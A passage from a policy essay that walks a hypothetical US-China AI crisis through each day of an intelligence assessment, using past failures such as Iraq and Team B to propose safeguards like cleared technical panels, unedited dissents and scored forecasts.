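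Officials can also exploit the other side's words. British intelligence sources said the KGB had used "bluster in Washington" to make the American threat look worse to Soviet leaders, which served the KGB's own interests. Some American officials suspected Britain of using the war scare to make President Reagan soften his policy.

Intelligence about a rival's fears can also help calm a crisis. Reagan learned of the Soviet alarm partly through Gordievsky's reports, and in June 1984 he called a CIA summary of the evidence "really scary." He had already softened his tone toward the Soviet Union that January, although Fischer thinks election-year polls were probably the main reason.

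More recently, in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, US intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders were worried about an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He later told the Senate that he had been certain President Trump did not intend one. Milley could reassure his counterpart because American agencies had detected the fear and taken it seriously.

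## Where would the safeguards fail in an AI crisis, and what would strengthen them?

An AI crisis might move too fast for a call like General Milley's. The following case is hypothetical, but most of the failures in it have happened before on subjects other than AI.

On a Monday, the CIA receives a report from an engineer at a Chinese laboratory. He claims that the laboratory is three weeks away from AI that can do its own research. No other source mentions this. Some of the president's advisers fear that such a system would improve itself so fast that the United States could never catch up. They want to sabotage the laboratory's data center, and to bomb it if sabotage fails. The president asks for an assessment by Thursday and plans to decide on Friday.

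### Monday: the question

In a crisis, the White House might give the National Intelligence Council (NIC) three days to answer the question, "Will China have self-improving AI this month unless we stop it?" Directive 203 governs how analysts answer a question, not how officials ask it. The council can normally reframe a bad question in its terms of reference, but a three-day deadline may not leave time to do so.

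In the Tren de Aragua case, analysts received a question worded to fit a law and still answered no, but they knew what it meant for a government to direct a gang. The phrase "AI that can do its own research" is less clear. It could describe a system that runs experiments chosen by people, one that replaces the whole research staff, or one that designs a far better successor. Laboratories already use AI to run experiments that people choose, so the engineer's report could be true and change very little.

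American experts haven't settled the matter for their own companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that described those companies as close to fully automating AI research. The think tank IFP examined the letter's claims and found that automation was advancing rapidly, but that researchers understood less about how much it would speed up further progress. The president most needs to know the size of that speed-up, because a laboratory that automated its research and gained only 20 percent in speed would not be an emergency.

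Analysts could agree on definitions before a crisis by writing a regular estimate of Chinese AI. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes a section on a National Intelligence Estimate of China's advances in biotechnology, but its intelligence provisions have no such section on AI. In December 2025, a House member introduced a bill to require an estimate of China's AI, according to AIP's *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025).

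Congress has mostly turned to other departments. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Congress gave NIST $10 million in fiscal 2026 to evaluate Chinese models and estimate the gap with American ones. A draft House spending bill would have the State Department report on China's progress toward AI that does research and improves itself, using "independent, publicly available benchmarks", according to the South China Morning Post. Amendments submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a Pentagon team to track China's progress toward artificial general intelligence, and a yearly Commerce Department report on China's advanced AI.

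Some of this would help, but public benchmarks cannot measure a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used. And if three departments each used their own definition, an adviser who wanted a strike could choose whichever answer best supported one. A single estimate that drew on the departments' separate assessments would make this harder.

A yearly estimate could be out of date within months, so the council would have to update the figures more often. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a letter noting that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community, but proposing better assessment as the remedy. Kuiken's argument is a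 poor reason to bomb a data center, but a good reason to fund research or improve security early, since those steps are useful even if China is further behind than feared.

### Tuesday: the source

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how reliable a source is. The agencies failed to pass on what they knew about Curveball's reliability, and the same could happen here for a legitimate reason. If China learned of the report, it could identify the engineer and kill him, so the CIA shows the report to only a dozen people, none of whom has ever trained a frontier model.

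Britain made this mistake before the Iraq war. In 2004 a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed British intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It found that defense intelligence experts had objected to how a government dossier described Iraq's chemical weapons. Their superiors overruled them because of a new report that the experts were not allowed to see. The report came from MI6, the foreign intelligence service, which withdrew it in 2003 after concluding that it was unreliable. Butler's committee thought the experts should have seen it.

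The agencies could give a small panel of AI researchers security clearances in advance and call them in within hours. The United States did something similar in September 1949, when an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. Analysts had thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953. Four outsiders, among them Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, reviewed the evidence and agreed that the dust came from a nuclear explosion. President Truman announced the Soviet test four days later.

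Oppenheimer and his colleagues had dust to examine, but an AI panel might have only one engineer's description. The panel could still ask whether his details made sense, whether the laboratory had enough chips, and what else would be true if he were right. It could also send him questions that someone who had only heard rumors could not answer.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends faster clearances or one-time access to classified information for leading AI companies and researchers. The purpose was to help them and the government exchange warnings about foreign threats, but researchers with clearances would also be easier to call on for outside reviews of intelligence estimates.

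The people who know most about frontier models usually work for companies with a stake in what an assessment concludes. A researcher whose employer wants tighter chip controls has a reason to find the engineer credible. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that only the federal government can and should evaluate foreign AI comprehensively for national security. An independent panel can also lose the public's trust. In 1979 an American satellite detected a flash near South Africa that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it probably was not one, and critics have suspected ever since that the panel gave President Carter the answer he preferred.

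The panel would therefore need some members from universities and government laboratories, and every panel member would have to disclose their financial interests. The panel should judge whether the report is technically plausible and leave the question of an attack to others. With those limits, a panel with imperfect members would be better than a dozen officials who cannot tell whether the engineer's claims make sense.

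### Wednesday: the draft

The Iraq estimate took about three weeks and mostly reused old papers, but the drafters in this case have a day and few such papers to draw on. Directive 203 lets them adapt its standards to the deadline, and a DNI could amend the directive.

In her July 2026 article, Curlee proposed that Congress put the standards into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee approved 14–3 in May, would do this. A DNI or agency head could add to the standards but not contradict them. Most papers would also need a separate section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives, and any change from earlier judgments.

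The bill exempts papers under 300 words and anything written for the President's Daily Brief from including that section. In this crisis, the most important paper would probably be a short item in the Daily Brief. It would still have to meet the standards, but its readers would have less information to check whether it did. The bill also requires analysts to use the likelihood terms "defined in Intelligence Community Directive 203", so a DNI could arguably change what "likely" means by amending the directive. The section on standards sets no penalty for breaking them.

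Even a flawless law would struggle to stop an official who deliberately slants intelligence. Tompkins thinks the present standards work well against unconscious bias but were never enough against deliberate political bias. A manager can describe the engineer accurately, mention an alternative and still write "likely" when the evidence supports "unlikely". Congress might also write rules into law that researchers later find useless, as some experiments have suggested about the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

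Tompkins would have analysts publish small judgments separately from the overall conclusion. For Chinese AI, these might cover how many chips a laboratory has, what its researchers have published, and whether it has shifted computing power from serving customers to research. Few officials would have a political reason to dispute a chip count. Analysts could also write most of these papers before a crisis, which would save time when one begins.

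He also proposes that they publish the evidence for and against every serious hypothesis, even when they strongly favor one. He concedes that this may look like a cop-out and that biased readers can still pick out the evidence they like. A president with one day to decide also needs a conclusion, so the small papers are most useful as preparation, and the crisis paper should still give a probability.

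The Senate's bill may not become law in this form. The House Intelligence Committee's summary of its own version lists no provision on analytic standards or the ombudsman. That version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and increase funding for their use of frontier models. Former DNI Avril Haines appointed such an officer, but it is unclear whether anyone still holds the post, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Analysts who use frontier models every day might become better at assessing Chinese ones, although the House provisions are mainly about using AI, not assessing a rival's.

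In 2025 Congress passed its intelligence bill by attaching it to the annual defense bill (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed the next defense bill, but only a committee had approved it in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

### Wednesday night: the dissent

An analyst at the Department of Energy calculates that the laboratory has too few chips to do what the engineer describes. Her supervisor moves this objection from the first paragraph to a footnote. The department's experts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes, and their doubts lost prominence in much the same way.

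She can complain to the Analytic Ombuds. But Barry Zulauf's inquiry into the 2020 election papers ended two months after the election, and she has about 36 hours. Her supervisor would also know at once who had complained, because so few people have seen the engineer's report.

Curlee wants Congress to protect the ombudsman like an inspector general. The ombudsman would report directly to the congressional committees, and nobody could remove him without advance written notice. Recent events suggest that the notice requirement is weak protection. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Notice would still make a dismissal more visible, and a direct line to Congress would let the ombudsman warn senators before Friday.

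Congress seems reluctant to go that far. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it rejected Senator Ron Wyden's proposal to add whistleblower protections to the 2027 bill by 9 votes to 8, with every Republican opposed. The bill does require inspectors general to tell whistleblowers within seven days how to contact the committees securely, but in this case the president would already have made his decision by then.

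No inquiry can correct an intelligence paper overnight. After the Butler review, British defense analysts could take their concerns to an independent counsellor, but he would also need time. The agencies therefore need a rule that does not depend on either. They could let any agency that disagrees write up to 100 words, which nobody else may edit, and print them directly under the main judgment. Agencies could use these dissents to defend their budgets or policies, but this drawback is minor because the president can see which agency wrote each dissent and ask why it disagrees.

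#### A second team in two days

The president could also ask for a second opinion, as the White House did before the bin Laden raid. But Team B showed that such a review can be skewed when the people who pick the reviewers want a particular answer. To avoid that, the NIC could name two small teams in advance. Both would answer the same question using the same evidence, with one making the best case that the engineer is right and the other that he is wrong.

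Two equal teams can give a false impression of balance. If the evidence is 95 to 5 against the engineer, a president who hears an hour from each side may think the odds are even. Each team should therefore tell the president how likely it thinks its side is to be right, even if the team arguing for the engineer gives him only a 15 percent chance. It may also be hard to find enough experts with security clearances for two teams. If so, hearing from two people who actually disagree would be better than hearing no debate.

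### Thursday: the briefing

Someone who summarizes a careful paper aloud can drop its caveats. In December 2002, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, CIA director George Tenet told President Bush that the case on Iraq's weapons was a "slam dunk." Tenet later said he had meant only that the public presentation could be stronger.

In this case, the person summarizing the paper might be the DNI, who also leads the White House task force on AI and has publicly opposed an American pause. The chief executive of an AI company might phone the president the same evening. Neither Directive 203 nor the Senate's bill limits what the president may hear or whom he may believe. After the attack on Iran in 2026, Senator Michael Bennet complained in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that senior officials had apparently discounted American assessments less optimistic than Israel's.

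Butler's committee wanted the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, to have experience of dealing with ministers at a very senior level and to be "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post." The idea is that an official who doesn't want another job has less reason to please the prime minister. An American president could choose a director of national intelligence on the same principle, but he could just as easily choose an ally, and the Senate might confirm the choice.

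#### What a short delay is worth

On Thursday the president might hear that he has no time for a technical panel. That is a claim about the harm of waiting, and analysts can help him check it. In the earlier invented figures for a strike on a data center, attacking does 400 units of harm and the project's success would do 1,000. If the engineer has a 50 percent chance of being right, attacking at once is the better choice on those figures.

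Now suppose a panel could report in five days and would be right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the project is real. The president attacks only if the panel believes the engineer.

| Is the project real? | What the panel concludes | Chance | Harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Real | 40% | 400 | 160 |
| Yes | Not real | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| No | Real | 10% | 400 | 40 |
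| No | Not real | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Waiting costs 300 on average, which is better than attacking at once. The project might of course succeed during those five days. If *q* is the chance that a real project would do so, the average cost of waiting becomes:

300 + 240*q*

This stays below 400 as long as *q* is less than about 42 percent. If a real project were equally likely to finish on any of the next 21 days, *q* would be about 24 percent and the loss from waiting would be about 357, so the president should still wait. A less accurate panel or a shorter deadline could change the answer, but he would at least be using an estimate of the deadline instead of relying only on the engineer's word, as he does now.

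#### More scrutiny for a treaty than for an attack

In its report on the 2027 bill, the Senate committee directed the NIC to assess the risks at least 90 days before the government licenses certain exports of AI technology or joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. A president would therefore have to wait for an assessment before signing a mutual pause with China, but not before bombing a Chinese data center.

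Existing law puts some limits on secret sabotage. If the sabotage is a covert action, the president must approve it in writing and normally give advance notice to the intelligence committees, or at least to eight congressional leaders. But he does not have to attach an intelligence estimate. Congress could require him to send the leaders the agencies' latest written judgment, including the probabilities and any dissents. This would take no extra time if analysts had already written it.

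A president could avoid the requirement by treating the sabotage as a military operation, which falls under different rules. He might also argue that Congress was interfering with his powers as commander in chief. The requirement would therefore work best on a president who was unsure of his case, because he would know that eight members of Congress, some from the other party, would read the doubts about it.

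#### Keeping score before the crisis

If three advisers give the president probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent for the same event, he has no good way to tell which to trust unless the government has been scoring their forecasts. Every three months, it could ask analysts, outside researchers and company experts to predict results that would soon be known, such as whether a Chinese model would pass a certain private test by June. Within a few years, Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts, would show who tended to exaggerate.

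Britain has tried something like this. In 2020 its government started Cosmic Bazaar, an internal website where officials forecast world events. *The Economist* reported that more than 1,000 people had taken part within about a year.

The best objection to scoring forecasts is that skill at predicting the next model release may not carry over to predicting a secret breakthrough, for which there is no track record. Scores would be more useful for exposing someone who has been wrong five times in the same direction. Both 2027 intelligence bills would bar intelligence employees from using secret information to bet on prediction markets. The bills follow the case of an American soldier accused of winning more than $400,000 by betting on the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Federal News Network reports. Both exempt authorized intelligence work, so the agencies could still run their own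 forecasting contests.

### Friday: the public announcement

The president decides to attack and wants to explain why on television. He can declassify the engineer's report and read it aloud without the footnotes. The White House did something similar in July 2026, when it released the undated CIA note about China and the 2020 election.

Curlee proposes that every intelligence document released to the public should at least identify the office that wrote it and the date. This small requirement would have exposed the weakness of the July note immediately. The Senate's 2027 bill would require the DNI and agency heads to notify the intelligence committees of certain declassifications, and the committee wants each notice to include a copy of the declassified material. But the provision applies to releases by the DNI and the agencies, so a president who declassified a report himself might not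 trigger it.

Britain's September 2002 dossier warned that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that the intelligence seemed to refer to battlefield weapons. Butler's committee called it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

In August 2013 David Cameron's government wanted to join a military strike on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. It published a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, who judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. He said the committee had high confidence in its assessments, except about why the government had attacked on that scale then. Members of Parliament could compare the letter with the prime minister's argument, and they voted against military action by 285 to 272. Many had reasons other than the intelligence,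 above all the memory of Iraq.

An American version could be a one-page letter signed by the chair of the NIC. An honest letter would have to disclose that the case depended on one engineer inside one laboratory, which might get him killed. Analysts could instead write "limited reporting" and give the probability and the main dissent without describing him. If even that is too dangerous to publish, the president should not publish the alarming part of the assessment either.

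### Afterwards: learning and retaliation

If the attack destroys the data center, it may also destroy the evidence. The president can say he prevented a catastrophe, China can say it was running a shopping service, and neither has to prove it. In Iraq, inspectors could search the country after the invasion. Before the attack, analysts should therefore write down what they would expect to learn later if the engineer was right, for example from intercepted messages or from researchers who leave the laboratory. Someone should also preserve every draft, because Zulauf found signs of political editing that reviewers of the finished papers had missed.

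The House bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that other major inspectors general have. Inspector General Christopher Fox argued in June that such powers could have preserved evidence and protected whistleblowers in earlier scandals, Federal News Network reported. The powers could also frighten analysts if he used them mainly to hunt for leaks.

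The analysts who doubted the engineer might lose their jobs, as the leaders of the NIC did after the Venezuela memo. Curlee would require that Congress receive written notice and an independent review by the ombudsman when someone removes the council's chair or a National Intelligence Officer. An agency that recalled or substantially revised a finished paper would have to explain why in writing to the committees and preserve any dissents. Under the proposals, an officer who lost a security clearance could appeal to a panel whose findings the agency head could no longer ignore, and officials could not revoke former officers' clearances in bulk.

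Notice would not save anyone's job. The NIC's leaders lost theirs publicly, and Congress did not get them reinstated. Binding appeals would offer real protection, but they would conflict with the president's constitutional claim to control secrets. In a 1988 case about a Navy employee, the Supreme Court gave that claim considerable weight but left Congress some room to legislate. The Senate's 2027 bill offers a partial remedy by requiring an agency to tell the committees the same day it refers a current or former intelligence employee for prosecution.

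#### What became of the objectivity survey

Congress has already enacted one modest fix, the yearly objectivity survey, but the law is weaker in one important respect than the plan in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

| | Senate proposal | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the survey | The head of each agency | The DNI's reviewers survey all the agencies, and five agencies also survey their own staff |
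| How long it lasts | Every year | Every year for the main survey, two years for the five agencies |
| Results | Agency heads send them to the committees | The survey provision does not require anyone to send them |

The five agencies must ask employees whether they see bias or politicization, which kinds of papers worry them most, and whether they took their concerns to an ombudsman. The CIA is not one of the five, but an older law requires its ombudsman to survey the staff. Congress also expanded a yearly report on complaints, which must now list each paper that someone brought to the ODNI's ombudsman. If three papers on Chinese AI appeared on that list in one year, senators would have good reason to ask questions before a crisis.

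Frightened employees may not answer honestly, and a survey held in the spring can't help an analyst who is pressured in the autumn. The survey also depends on senators asking for the results, since the law does not require anyone to deliver them.

### Repairs that need a willing president

Some measures to strengthen the safeguards depend on the president's cooperation during the crisis. Congress, the agencies or outsiders could put others in place beforehand, though a determined president could get around most of those.

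| Repair | Who could make it | What an unwilling president could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Regular estimate of Chinese AI with fixed definitions | The NIC, or Congress by law | Ignore it or replace its authors |
| Technical panel cleared in advance | The agencies, with money from Congress | Deny the panel access to the report |
| Standards in law | Congress | Rely on raw reports or a policy office |
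| Unedited dissents | The DNI, or Congress by law | Skip the written paper and ask for an oral briefing |
| Ombudsman with an inspector general's protections | Congress | Dismiss him and fight in court |
| Balanced second teams | The DNI or the president | Decide before they finish |
| Estimate sent to congressional leaders before sabotage | Congress | Call the sabotage a military operation |
| Scored forecasts | The agencies, or outside researchers using public questions | Ignore the scores |
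| Binding clearance appeals | Congress | Challenge the law or delay compliance |

Even the changes that Congress can make normally need the president's signature, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Attaching them to the defense bill helps, since few presidents want to veto a bill that includes military pay. Committees can also act without a new law by hiring people who understand frontier models, requesting an estimate of Chinese AI capabilities, and holding up nominations until it arrives.

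Curlee doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, and thinks reforms should aim to increase the friction it faces. She also wants a public inquiry like the Church Committee, which investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies in 1975, because analysts will not trust new protections until they see consequences for breaking the old ones. Friction could matter a lot in the invented case. If a printed dissent or a senator's call delayed the attack by a week, the panel could report and the engineer might have time to answer its questions.
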